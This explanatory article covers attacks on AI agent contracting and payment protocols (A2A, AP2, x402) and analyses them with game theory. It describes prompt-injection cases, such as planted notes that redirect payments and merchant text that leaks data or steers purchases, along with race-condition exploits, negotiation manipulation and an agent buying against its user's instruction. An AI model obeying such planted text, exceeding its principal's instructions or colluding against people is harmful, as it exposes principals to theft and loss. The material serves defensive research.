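# How AI agents' contracting and payment protocols can be hijacked, and what contract theory and mechanism design say about it

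## How AI agents find each other, agree and pay

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. The agent's principal is the person or firm that delegates the task and bears the consequences. Since late 2024, technology companies have published shared protocols that let agents use outside tools, hire other agents and spend money. A contracting protocol is the fixed set of messages and steps by which agents find each other, agree on terms, carry them out and pay.

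Because these steps end in a payment, people will try to manipulate them. Some attacks are ordinary computer crime. Others break no rules, and the useful theory for those comes from economics, where researchers have studied since the 1960s how to write rules for participants who will exploit them for their own gain.

### From the Contract Net to x402

The computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net Protocol in 1980 for sharing work among networked computers. A machine with a job to assign, called the manager, broadcast it to the others. Machines with spare capacity sent bids, and the manager gave the job to the most suitable bidder. The winner sent back its results, sometimes after subcontracting parts of the job in the same way. All the machines worked for one designer toward one goal, so a dishonest bid offered no advantage.

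Agents that work for rival principals have plenty to gain from negotiating. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that the two most widely used agent protocols specify how messages travel and how agents discover each other, but do not ensure that a negotiation ends in a sensible or fair result.

Anthropic released the older of the two, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the current specification, the fifth, and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog.

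Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A). According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, agents use MCP to call tools and A2A to delegate work to other agents. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and lists production uses in finance, supply chains and Huawei's phone assistant.

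Neither protocol covers an agent's authority to pay. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill that gap. According to AP2's site, the protocol is at version 0.2 and has been donated to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Adoption is limited. In late July 2026, *AP2*, a page in the software vendor Lumar's documentation, still listed the protocol as in "early pilots".

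The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been almost unused for decades. That December, Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) presented the second version in *Introducing x402 V2* and reported over 100 million payments in x402's first months. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) opened a foundation to run the protocol, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

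Membership lists and download counts are weak evidence of how much money moves, but x402's payments leave a public record. HODL FM's *Big Tech Backs x402 Open Payment Protocol*, a crypto news item that relies on counts from Dune Analytics, reports 13.7 million transactions for one week of November 2025 but only between about 29,000 and 1.1 million a week in 2026. Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google, Microsoft and Amazon* also describes daily volume as modest, and mentions a competitor, the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm.

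### One purchase, step by step

A small manufacturer might want a product manual translated into Polish by Friday for at most €400 and leave the whole job to its agent.

A buyer's agent first needs to find agents that could do the work. Under A2A, an agent that offers services publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its name, skills, network addresses and login requirements. The standard specifies the card's format but does not ensure that its contents are true. The buyer's agent reads the skills section when deciding where to send work, and Ghumare considers the examples in that section closer to product copy than to documentation.

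Since version 1.0 of A2A, a publisher can choose to sign its card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a valid signature helps to show that a recognised signer issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show whether one company is behind six of the eight translators on the list. Registration can confirm who a provider is without confirming that it can do the job, according to *SoK*, a survey by Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) of agent marketplaces that run without a central platform.

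The agents bargain through A2A messages, which can contain text, files or structured data. A2A sets no rules for the bargaining, so the manufacturer relies on its agent's judgement for nearly everything, including whether €380 is a fair price, whether to mention the €400 ceiling, and whether to believe that another client wants the same slot.

Suppose the two agents settle on €350. AP2 records the deal in signed documents. The translation firm signs a checkout stating what it will supply and the price. The manufacturer's side responds with two mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the translation firm that the agent may make this purchase, and the Payment Mandate proves to the firms handling the payment that the agent may pay for it. Both mandates identify the checkout by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the checkout, so nobody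 can use an approval for one order on another.

If the manufacturer's owner is at the screen, she reads the final checkout and signs. If she will be away, she signs "open" mandates beforehand, which contain constraints on the purchase and the public key of the agent that may act within them. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the payment firms use deterministic code to check that the purchase fits the constraints. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent itself as a potential attacker and bars language models from the screen where the user gives consent.

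These are good precautions, but they start too late to catch a bad decision. A €399 contract for a dreadful translation still satisfies a €400 ceiling. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Oddly, AP2 also relies on the agent, which its designers distrust, to stop one open mandate from covering several purchases. The agent must not present another mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the last one.

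The translation firm's agent now does the work. A2A represents the job as a task that passes through named states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The manufacturer's agent sees those states and, at the end, the finished file, but not the other agent's model, tools or plan. The translation firm's agent itself reports that the task is "completed". Out of the manufacturer's agent's view, it may also call a dictionary through MCP or buy something, such as a technical glossary at a cent per query.

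x402 suits sales like the glossary. Polygon's documentation describes the process, which takes two round trips and requires no account. The buying agent requests the page, and the server answers with code 402 and a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server then checks the payment, settles it on a blockchain and returns the page with a receipt. Many servers leave the checking and settling to an outside service called a facilitator, which never holds the funds, according to Cloudflare's documentation. The buyer takes on trust both the quality of the glossary and the payment address the server provides.

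The important question for the translation is whether payment depends on its quality. Sun and colleagues find that AP2 and x402 authorise payment without establishing that the work matches the order. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until stated conditions are met, does not guarantee quality either, because it can work as designed and still release the money on the approval of an evaluator who barely looked at the file. None of the 12 systems and standards in the survey fully met the survey's test for limiting the acceptance of work that does not match the order. Seven met it with restrictions or extra assumptions, and five did not meet it.

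If the Polish translation turns out to be gibberish, the manufacturer can bring the mandates and receipts to a dispute as strong evidence of what each side saw and signed. A signed checkout doesn't show whether the translation was good, however, and AP2 leaves it to others to determine how the evidence should be used to decide the case.

### Three ways to hijack a deal

"Hijacking" is mainly a security term for an intruder taking over something such as a login session or a payment address. Economists describe related behaviour as manipulation, misreporting, moral hazard or collusion, usually by a legitimate participant acting in its own interest. In the broad sense that covers both, hijacking means taking control of the outcome of an interaction against the interest of a party that relied on the protocol.

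A structural attack uses a flaw in the protocol or platform and works whichever AI model the agent runs. For example, a payment server might check the budget first and record the spending a moment later. An attacker who sends two requests at the same instant can then get both paid, even if the budget covers only one. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) formally defines an attack as structural if, for every language model, some way of running it succeeds with probability 1.

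A semantic attack works through the content an agent reads, so its success depends on the model. The usual form is prompt injection, which hides instructions in that content to make the agent obey them instead of its principal. Louck gives the example of a payment service whose marketplace description includes a "compliance note" telling agents to route all payments to the attacker's address. Several commercial models followed the note, while Claude 3 Haiku refused. The boundary between semantic and structural attacks is blurry here, because the marketplace had a structural flaw: it delivered the poisoned description to every agent without checking it. Only the last step depended on the model.

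Louck's scheme does not cover incentive attacks, which use only moves that the rules allow and work because of what the rules reward. If a translator is paid by the word, the manual comes back longer than it needs to be. Nobody has broken into anything or deceived the buyer's agent. Better code or a model that is harder to deceive would not fix the problem, because the fault lies in the payment rule.

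### Games, threats and commitments

Game theory is the standard tool for finding such faults. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

In the manual example, the finished translation is worth €500 to the manufacturer, and €350 is due on delivery. The translation firm now demands €390 and threatens to delete the file otherwise. If the manufacturer believes the threat, it pays, because paying leaves it €110 better off and refusing leaves it with nothing. The firm never has to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better given the other's strategy.

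It is also a bluff. If the manufacturer refuses, the firm must choose between delivering for €350 and deleting the file for nothing, so it will deliver. Subgame perfect equilibrium is the refinement that rules out such bluffs by requiring strategies to be best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium here, the manufacturer refuses and the firm delivers at the agreed price.

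The firm could instead give the file to a program that will delete it at noon unless €390 arrives, and prove to the manufacturer that nobody can stop the program. The bluff would then become a commitment, a binding choice of future behaviour that others can see and its maker cannot revoke. The manufacturer's best reply would be to pay. The firm gains by giving up an option, which people find strange at first. Commitments also make honest trade possible. A buyer can lock money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and carries out its terms automatically. This gives a stranger a reason to start work.

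Two research funders are paying for work on this. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that AI is making it far easier to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. ARIA wants agents to contract securely without intermediaries, partly so that their dealings need not all pass through a few platforms that see everything. It hopes agents can use some abilities, including credible commitment, in ways people cannot, and it plans an arena for adversarial testing of the resulting tools. It also concedes that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against humans. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 funding call partly inspired by ARIA's thesis, asks for ways to strengthen existing protocols. It warns that their designers tend to put usefulness before security and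 that the protocols will be hard to replace once widely adopted. It also seeks ways for agents to make promises that hold without a third party to enforce them, for instance by handing a decision to a sub-agent whose code others can check. Finally, it asks for defences against fake identities, threats and malicious delegates.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rules that produce it, whereas game theory takes the rules as given and predicts behaviour. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' messages into an outcome and payments. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) represents it as the set of messages each party may send and a function *g* from those messages to an outcome.

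The classic example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Say agents for two firms, Alder and Birch, bid for an hour of computer time that is worth €10 to Alder and €6 to Birch. If both bid these amounts, Alder wins, pays €6 and gains €4.

Alder can't do better than bidding 10, whatever Birch bids. If Birch bids *p*, Alder gains 10 − *p* by winning and 0 by losing, so Alder's own bid affects only whether it wins. Alder wants to win exactly when *p* is below 10, and a bid of 10 achieves that. Against Birch's bid of 6, a bid of 7 would still win and still cost €6, a bid of 5 would lose the €4 gain, and a bid of 20 would make no difference. Against a bid of 12, however, a bid of 20 would win the hour at a loss of €2. The same reasoning holds for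 Birch, which could outbid Alder only by paying €10 for something worth €6 to it.

A mechanism with this property is truthful: no party gains by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. In Novikov's notation, with θᵢ for party *i*'s true type (here, its value for the hour), θᵢ′ for any false report, θ₋ᵢ for the others' reports, *F* for the outcome the reports produce and *u*ᵢ for party *i*'s payoff, the condition is

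*u*ᵢ(*F*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*F*(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

The auction is also individually rational, which means that nobody is worse off for taking part. An honest bidder either loses and pays nothing or wins and pays no more than the item is worth to it.

Truthfulness is a stronger property than Nash equilibrium. Suppose Birch bids €11 and Alder bids €0. Birch wins and pays nothing. Alder could win only by paying €11 for something worth €10 to it, so neither firm wants to change its bid. This is also a Nash equilibrium, even though the hour goes to the firm that values it less. Alder would bid €0 only if it expected to be outbid, whereas bidding €10 does at least as well for Alder as any other bid, whatever Birch bids.

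All of this assumes that each bidder is a single party, that the auctioneer follows the rules, and that nobody has made a side deal. It also assumes that the agent submits the best bid, which needs testing when the agent is a language model. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of such an auction with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials. The right bidder still won every trial with both models, but 30 trials per model in a setting where nobody tried to mislead the bidders give little reason for confidence.

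### Paying for effort nobody can see

Contract theory, as it applies to delegated work, is about giving a party a reason to put in effort after the deal is made. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) contrasts this with mechanism design, which gives people a reason to report truthfully what they know, as in an auction. The principal cannot see the effort, only results that depend partly on luck, so it ties payment to results. The paper's example is an AI agent that writes a marketing campaign. Providers now mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes, and neither price depends on whether the campaign sells anything, as a share of the profit would. The boundary between the fields is a matter of convention, and Novikov counts contract theory as part of mechanism design.

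The translation job has both problems. Each translation firm knows its own costs, and the winner then decides how carefully to proofread. The manufacturer could run the second-price auction in reverse, so that the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Every firm would then have reason to report its costs honestly. But the auction would not make the winner proofread carefully, and it might even select the firm that proofreads least, because a firm that plans to skip proofreading can honestly report the lowest cost.

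## Security flaws that redirect a deal or a payment

In the second-price auction, honest bidding is best only if the auctioneer receives the bids that the bidders sent. Suppose Alder again bids €10 for the hour of computer time and Birch bids €6, but an intruder working for the seller can read Alder's bid and change Birch's to ten cents below it. Alder now pays €9.90 instead of €6. Alder would have done better to bid €7, because it would then have paid €6.90.

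The published rules are a function *g*(*a*, *b*) of Alder's bid *a* and Birch's bid *b*. An intruder who replaces Birch's bid with *h*(*a*, *b*) changes the rules in effect to *g*(*a*, *h*(*a*, *b*)). The proof that honest bidding is Alder's best strategy requires the price Alder faces to be independent of Alder's own bid. Birch's real bid would meet that condition, but the forged bid depends on *a*, so the theorem doesn't apply even though the auctioneer has followed the published rules exactly.

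An attacker can steal a payment by forging the payment address, without changing any bids. Alder wins and unknowingly sends the €6 payment to a stranger. The truthfulness condition can hold even if the seller never receives the money, because it only compares what Alder gains from different bids.

If the intruder can send any message in anyone's name, a designer cannot deter it by treating it as one more player and writing rules that give it no reason to cheat. A mechanism's outcome depends only on the messages it receives, so an impostor and the real seller get the same treatment when their messages are identical. Mechanism design is useful only once signatures and verified addresses make those messages different.

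### Louck's 33 findings

Louck searched three platforms for flaws of this kind. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents and pays them through escrow on a blockchain. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a programming framework whose agents find each other through a central registry, the Almanac. The third platform is AP2, which Louck studied through its published sample code. The study lists 11 findings in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the CoralOS entries is a combination of three others, so the total of 33 covers 32 separate flaws. Louck sorts them by root cause:

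| Root cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No integrity check on registry or marketplace content | 3 | A uAgents program accepts whatever network address the registry's reply gives for another agent |
| Payment details or identity from an unverified source | 3 | CoralOS pays into whatever wallet a remote server names |
| Secrets in places where others can read them | 4 | CoralOS writes agents' session secrets to its logs |
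| A gap in time between a check and the action it permits | 9 | AP2's sample code can accept one payment token twice |
| Missing or unenforced permissions | 13 | AP2's Python sample lets unidentified callers reach its checkout tools |
| A model that obeys instructions in a poisoned description | 0 as main cause | The false "compliance note" about where to send payments |

The flaws vary widely in seriousness. In one uAgents bug, the program creates two wallet keys, uses one and saves the other, so after a restart the owner loses access to money sent to the first wallet. No attacker causes this or gains from it.

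Louck classifies the first five causes as structural and the last as semantic. In the formal definition of a structural attack, the attacker can control a service, read traffic and logs, or send simultaneous requests, but cannot break the cryptography.

An attack that works half the time on every model fits neither definition, because a structural attack must be able to succeed with certainty on every model and a semantic attack's success rate must vary between models. The structural definition also lets the attacker choose the most favourable execution. The 100% success rates that Louck reports for structural attacks therefore follow partly from the definition, and are a poor guide to how often an attack would work under ordinary conditions.

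An attacker can combine three of the CoralOS flaws to redirect a payment. CoralOS accepts marketplace listings without checking their origin, so an attacker can plant a payment service that looks legitimate. When a buyer's system launches that service, a session secret leaks into the server's logs, and anyone who can read the logs can take over the session. CoralOS also gets the address of the wallet to pay from a remote server, without verifying who owns the wallet. The buyer's escrow then names the attacker as the beneficiary. Louck ran all three stages in one test but stopped at the payment request, so not even test currency moved.

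### Double spending

AP2's sample code checks whether a single-use payment token has been used, makes the payment, and only then marks the token as used, so two simultaneous requests can both use the same token.

Louck reproduced this token store and ran 200 trials of each set-up. When a single process handled both requests, the token never produced two payments. With two processes, it did so in 30% of trials when the gap between reading and changing the mark was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds, and in 100% when Louck synchronised the processes. Large services normally run many processes, so the single-process result is weak evidence that they are safe. Louck's *AIP-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark of 16 scenarios from the study, describes the same race as possible within one process, which contradicts the experiment.

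The well-established fix is for the database to check that a token is unused and mark it as used in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If two requests arrive at the same time, exactly one succeeds.

### The same false note, eight models

Louck measured the semantic part of the problem separately. Eight models from five providers read a payment service's description containing a false instruction about where to send money. Louck ran 20 trials for each combination of three wordings and three randomness settings, or 180 trials per model and 1,440 in all. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose the attacker's address for the payment.

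GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in every trial, Mistral Large in 99%, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though AIP-Bench lists Sonnet at 2%.

Louck attributes the difference to alignment training, because the small Haiku model resisted while the larger GPT-4o often complied. Size alone therefore cannot explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary training, so it cannot show what does. Several of the models date from 2024. The experiment also used three wordings fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting the note until it worked.

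### A checkpoint between agents and services

Louck's proposed defence, PCAT, is a program that inspects the web traffic between agents and commerce services. It runs five checks.

The check on registries and marketplaces requires them to sign their replies and blocks any reply from a registered service that arrives unsigned or altered. In Louck's tests, this stopped both a rogue marketplace and a false Almanac. The check works only if registries agree to sign, and it does not stop a dishonest listing that a genuine registry has accepted and signed.

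For payment addresses, PCAT requires proof of the caller's identity and looks up whether that identity may use the wallet. It blocked all six forgeries in the tests and let the authorised wallet through. The operator has to provide the lookup service. Without one, PCAT records the request but lets it pass.

PCAT also blocks redirects to unapproved sites and requests that another website forges in a logged-in user's name. It can only warn about secrets in web addresses, because the platform has to stop putting them there.

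To prevent double spending, PCAT checks and updates the payment record in one indivisible step. Louck sent the two-process requests through it and saw no double payments in 200 trials. Four copies of PCAT sharing one database also allowed none in 200 trials. The formal proof covers only a single process, and the shared version depends on the database making each update indivisible.

The remaining check lets only registered callers use sensitive tools, such as the one that completes a checkout. It covers tools called over the web but not tools that run on the agent's own machine.

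With these checks, successful attacks fell to zero for four of the five structural causes, and PCAT raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless requests. The drop to zero excludes 14 of the 33 findings, which PCAT cannot detect. These include flaws in AP2's certificate checking and in how CoralOS routes events to agents, although AIP-Bench marks both as covered. Louck also found and fixed several security bugs in PCAT itself, and recommends an independent review before anyone deploys it.

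### How far the findings reach

Louck assumed default configurations, so ordinary precautions, such as turning off the detailed logging that exposes CoralOS's secrets, would remove some of the flaws. Louck ran 11 of the 33 attacks against live software and established nearly all the others by analysing code.

AP2 has the least live evidence, which covers only one of its 14 flaws. Louck describes all three as production platforms, but Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, had to build their own AP2 testbed because no complete public deployment was available. Eleven of the AP2 flaws are in sample code, so a firm that writes its own software might avoid them. The other three are gaps in the specification, one of which lets an agent supply a user's email address without proving that it acts for that user.

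Louck notified the three developers on 6 July 2026 and withheld the exploit details until 4 October. By late July, Google's bug-reward programme had declined the AP2 reports, and Louck was still waiting for responses from CoralOS and Fetch.ai. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS had fixed one flaw, a race condition in its spending budget, but left the other ten unfixed. CoralOS had also fixed an earlier flaw that let attackers impersonate an agent, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-30969*, an entry in a public database of software flaws.

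### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2's designers write that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and instead try to limit the damage with constraints in a mandate. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases that the user approves on screen, leaves these constraints blank. AP2's software finds no violations when they are blank.

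Louck and colleagues built on Debi and Zhu's *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which they believe is the first published prompt-injection attack on AP2. That study ran ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. Louck and colleagues tested three attacks on a larger scale, each delivered through text that a merchant controls. An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of trials, and an instruction to alter the shopping cart worked in 56%. The third attack, a single factual claim about stock or about how two products are related, moved the agent to a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. These rates are for Gemini Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

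The factual claim is the most troubling of the three. A model can learn to refuse instructions in a product listing, but a claim that one shoe replaces another is the kind of information a listing should contain. The claim worked on all 17 Google models in the study. On one of the two models from other companies, it worked in only 1.2% of trials, so resistance seems possible. Shoppers have no good way of knowing whether the model buying for them is resistant.

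Their defence, A-VIP, ties each lookup of payment details to the customer's own session and each item in the cart to the listing that the agent saw. Both checks compare data fields and don't judge the text. They blocked the two instruction attacks with no false alarms. An attack that uses a factual claim leaves every field consistent, so A-VIP can only ask the customer to confirm spending that the order did not authorise. It misses this attack when the merchant's favoured product costs no more than the alternative.

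Google accepted the report about leaked payment details as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. When Louck and colleagues published in September 2026, the fix was still in progress and they could still reproduce the leak. *Poisoned Mandates*, which Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes five more attacks that begin with text in one product description. The attacker only needs to be a registered merchant with an ordinary shop.

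Aviv and colleagues catalogue 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of deploying it, and rate eight as high risk. Their score averages a conventional severity rating with a rating for features such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiplies the average by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. Poisoning the information an agent reads before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7. Reusing an old mandate has a higher conventional severity, 8.9, but scores only 6.3 in a system with one agent on each side. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much an attack involves AI, so it is a doubtful guide to what a firm should fix first.

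If the buyer's and seller's agents use the same tool server, whoever controls that server can distort what both sides of a deal see.

### Paying once and collecting many times

In x402, most of the known flaws cost the seller money. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the buyer's signature covers the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a single-use number, but not the item. In all 100 test rounds, a payment signed for one item bought a different item at the same price. None of Coinbase's four official software kits had a sound check against this. Here the seller still receives the right amount, so the harm is mainly that the substitution can bypass stock limits or access restrictions.

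Timing flaws cause bigger losses. Verifying a signature takes milliseconds but settling the payment takes longer, so a seller that delivers before settlement is giving credit to a stranger. Ling and colleagues sent 20 simultaneous requests with the same payment in each of 50 rounds, and in 6% of rounds they received two deliveries for one settled payment. They also sent a burst of 50 requests to a live service that sells AI-generated text and lets customers authorise spending up to a maximum. The service answered all 50, but only four of the payments settled.

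Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, obtained 248 deliveries from a live service with a single payment. They also found that, in one version of the protocol, an onlooker can submit the buyer's payment authorisation before the seller's payment service does, so the buyer pays but the server refuses to deliver. A deal can also go wrong earlier, while the agent is choosing a seller. In tests of x402's service directory, one server with a carefully written description received 71.8% of agents' choices.

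Li and colleagues prove that a seller can make unpaid delivery as unlikely as it wants by waiting longer before delivering. If the seller waits until the blockchain has added *k* further blocks, the chance that the payment later disappears is at most *e*^(−α*k*), where α depends on the blockchain. The proof assumes the payment service reports honestly. To stop a payment from being reused, the seller has to record the payment and the item together before delivering. Waiting reduces the speed that makes x402 attractive for purchases of a cent or two.

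One problem that Ling and colleagues describe would survive perfect code. Many AI services charge by the length of the visible answer, although the model may also do a large and variable amount of hidden "thinking" at the seller's expense. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anything from *C*min to *C*max, and the seller charges *P*. An honest customer with a cheap request pays *P*/*C*min times its cost, while an attacker with an expensive one uses *C*max/*P* times what it pays for. Multiplying the two gives

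(*P*/*C*min) × (*C*max/*P*) = *C*max/*C*min,

whatever the price. At least one of the two ratios must therefore be as large as √(*C*max/*C*min). If costs run from 1 cent to 9 cents, the best compromise is to charge 3 cents, which overcharges the cheapest requests threefold and recovers a third of the cost of the dearest. Ling and colleagues estimate that attackers could obtain between 35 and 3,213 times what they pay for, depending on the model, but these are projections that rest partly on other published research.

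x402 can also give away information. *Hardening x402* (2026) draws attention to three text fields in each payment request: the address of the item, a description and a reason. They go unfiltered to the seller's server and then to the payment service, and can include names or email addresses. A seller that learns why a buyer wants something may also have a better idea of what the buyer would pay.

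### What AP2's signed records settle

If the manufacturer and the translation firm disagree about the price, AP2's mandates and receipts can show that the firm offered the job at €350, that the manufacturer's side approved that offer, and that nobody has altered it since. When an agent buys something while the user is away, these records can also show whether it stayed within the limits the user signed.

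These conclusions hold only if the software works as specified and both sides kept the records. Louck found that AP2's Python sample skips part of its certificate check when a file is missing, so it would then accept an approval that no trusted party had issued. A court would need to know whether the merchant's software had the same fault.

Even reliable records include the order but not the sentence in a listing that led the agent to place it. For marketplace purchases, they may also name the marketplace but not the smaller seller that supplied the goods.

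Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. AP2 would help if everyone used it properly, because the shopper could point to the absence of a signed mandate.

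Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of the task before the agent starts, and that each company's records refer to that version. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would not expressly require the companies involved to link their records.

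## Manipulating what an agent accepts in a negotiation

A purchase can have valid signatures and the right payment address even though the buyer's agent agreed to a terrible price. A2A sets no rules for bargaining, so the price depends largely on what each agent believes about its alternatives, and each gets much of its information about them from the other side. Bargaining theory can be used to calculate how much a party gains by planting a false belief.

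### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple form of haggling in which two parties divide a sum. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. This can go on forever, but each round that passes reduces the value of a deal, multiplying it by a discount factor δ, say 0.9 for both parties.

Call the proposer's equilibrium share *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* today. The proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add up to the whole, so

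*x* + δ*x* = 1, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder about 0.474. Rubinstein proved that the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the parties agree to this split in the first round.

The Polish manual is worth €500 to the manufacturer. If the work costs the translation firm €200, the two have €300 to divide. The firm will ask for about €358 if it makes the first offer, and the manufacturer will offer about €342 if it goes first.

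Suppose the firm makes the first offer and adds that another client will take the slot in five minutes. If the manufacturer's agent believes this is the last round, it expects to gain nothing by refusing, so its best reply is to accept any price below €500. The smallest share it will accept has dropped from 0.474 to almost zero, and only the €400 ceiling in its mandate limits what it pays.

The agent will accept less even if it is only partly convinced. If it thinks a refusal will end the talks with probability *q*, the least it will accept is (1 − *q*) × 0.474. When *q* is one quarter, the firm can already ask for €393.

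Subgame perfection does not protect the manufacturer against a false claim that there is a rival client. The manufacturer could dismiss the firm's earlier threat to delete the file, because carrying it out would have hurt the firm. But if the manufacturer believes the claim about a rival client, then even if its reasoning is flawless, it starts from a false description of the game.

A lie about patience could work nearly as well. If the two sides have different discount factors, δₚ for the proposer and δᵣ for the responder, the proposer's share is (1 − δᵣ)/(1 − δₚδᵣ). If the manufacturer's agent comes to believe that the firm hardly minds waiting and has a discount factor of 0.99, the firm's predicted share rises from 0.526 to 0.917. Experiments suggest, however, that language models respond to patience much less sharply than the theory predicts.

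### Beliefs, objectives and options

False deadlines change an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it refuses. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Agents who knew only the total time at the start closed 4% of deals. When each incoming message included the number of seconds left, they closed 32%. They closed even more when a message told them that the deadline was near and to act with urgency, without saying how much time was left.

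In that experiment the deadline was real, and closing a deal was usually good for both sides. But the line appeared at the start of the other agent's message, where a dishonest counterparty could put one. Sehgal and colleagues did not test a lying counterparty, so it remains unknown how much a model would give away under a false deadline.

Anchoring means opening with an extreme offer to pull later offers toward it. In Rubinstein's game this is pointless, because the other side refuses and both lose a round. It can work when the responder doesn't know the proposer's costs and takes a high price as evidence of them, or when a model drifts toward the first number it reads. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus (the total gain from a deal). It also did best when three companies' top models bargained with each other,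 taking 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. This correlation doesn't establish that its opening offers caused its results, because the models differ in much more than their opening offers.

An invented credential changes what the agent believes the goods are worth. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller can gain from one sentence. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a recommendation from relevant experts offset a 19.8% higher price. If that carried over to a €350 translation, the seller could charge about €69 more and still be chosen half the time.

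With Claude Sonnet, the same sentence offset a price increase of only 1.6%, mainly because Sonnet reacts strongly to price. When prices were equal, it still tended to choose the endorsed product. Claims of scarcity offset at most 2% on any model with a usable result, and Sonnet avoided the product with "only a few left". Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim as true, so paying extra for an endorsement was not necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake if the seller made the endorsement up, and the text of a listing doesn't show whether an endorsement is real.

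A leaked reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept, changes the other side's beliefs instead. If the translation firm learns about the €400 ceiling, it can ask for €400 and refuse to go lower. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes a scripted opponent that does this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose work the benchmark cites, found, however, that language models frequently fail to exploit a known reservation price.

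An agent can reveal its price limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four clues an observer can use: how fast the agent replies, how large its concessions are, what path they follow and how many rounds it takes to settle. AP2 adds a more direct risk because merchants check purchases against limits the user signed. A merchant that sees those limits before quoting a price knows how much it can charge.

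Injected instructions change the agent's objective. An agent that obeys one is no longer bargaining for its principal, so making it a better negotiator wouldn't help. Louck measured this for payment addresses in 1,440 injection trials, but an instruction to accept the first price would work the same way.

Finally, an attacker can make the agent believe it has fewer options, for example by falsely saying that every rival has closed. It can also remove the options themselves, without lying, by getting the agent to pay before any rival has had time to answer.

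### Fake awards and fast replies

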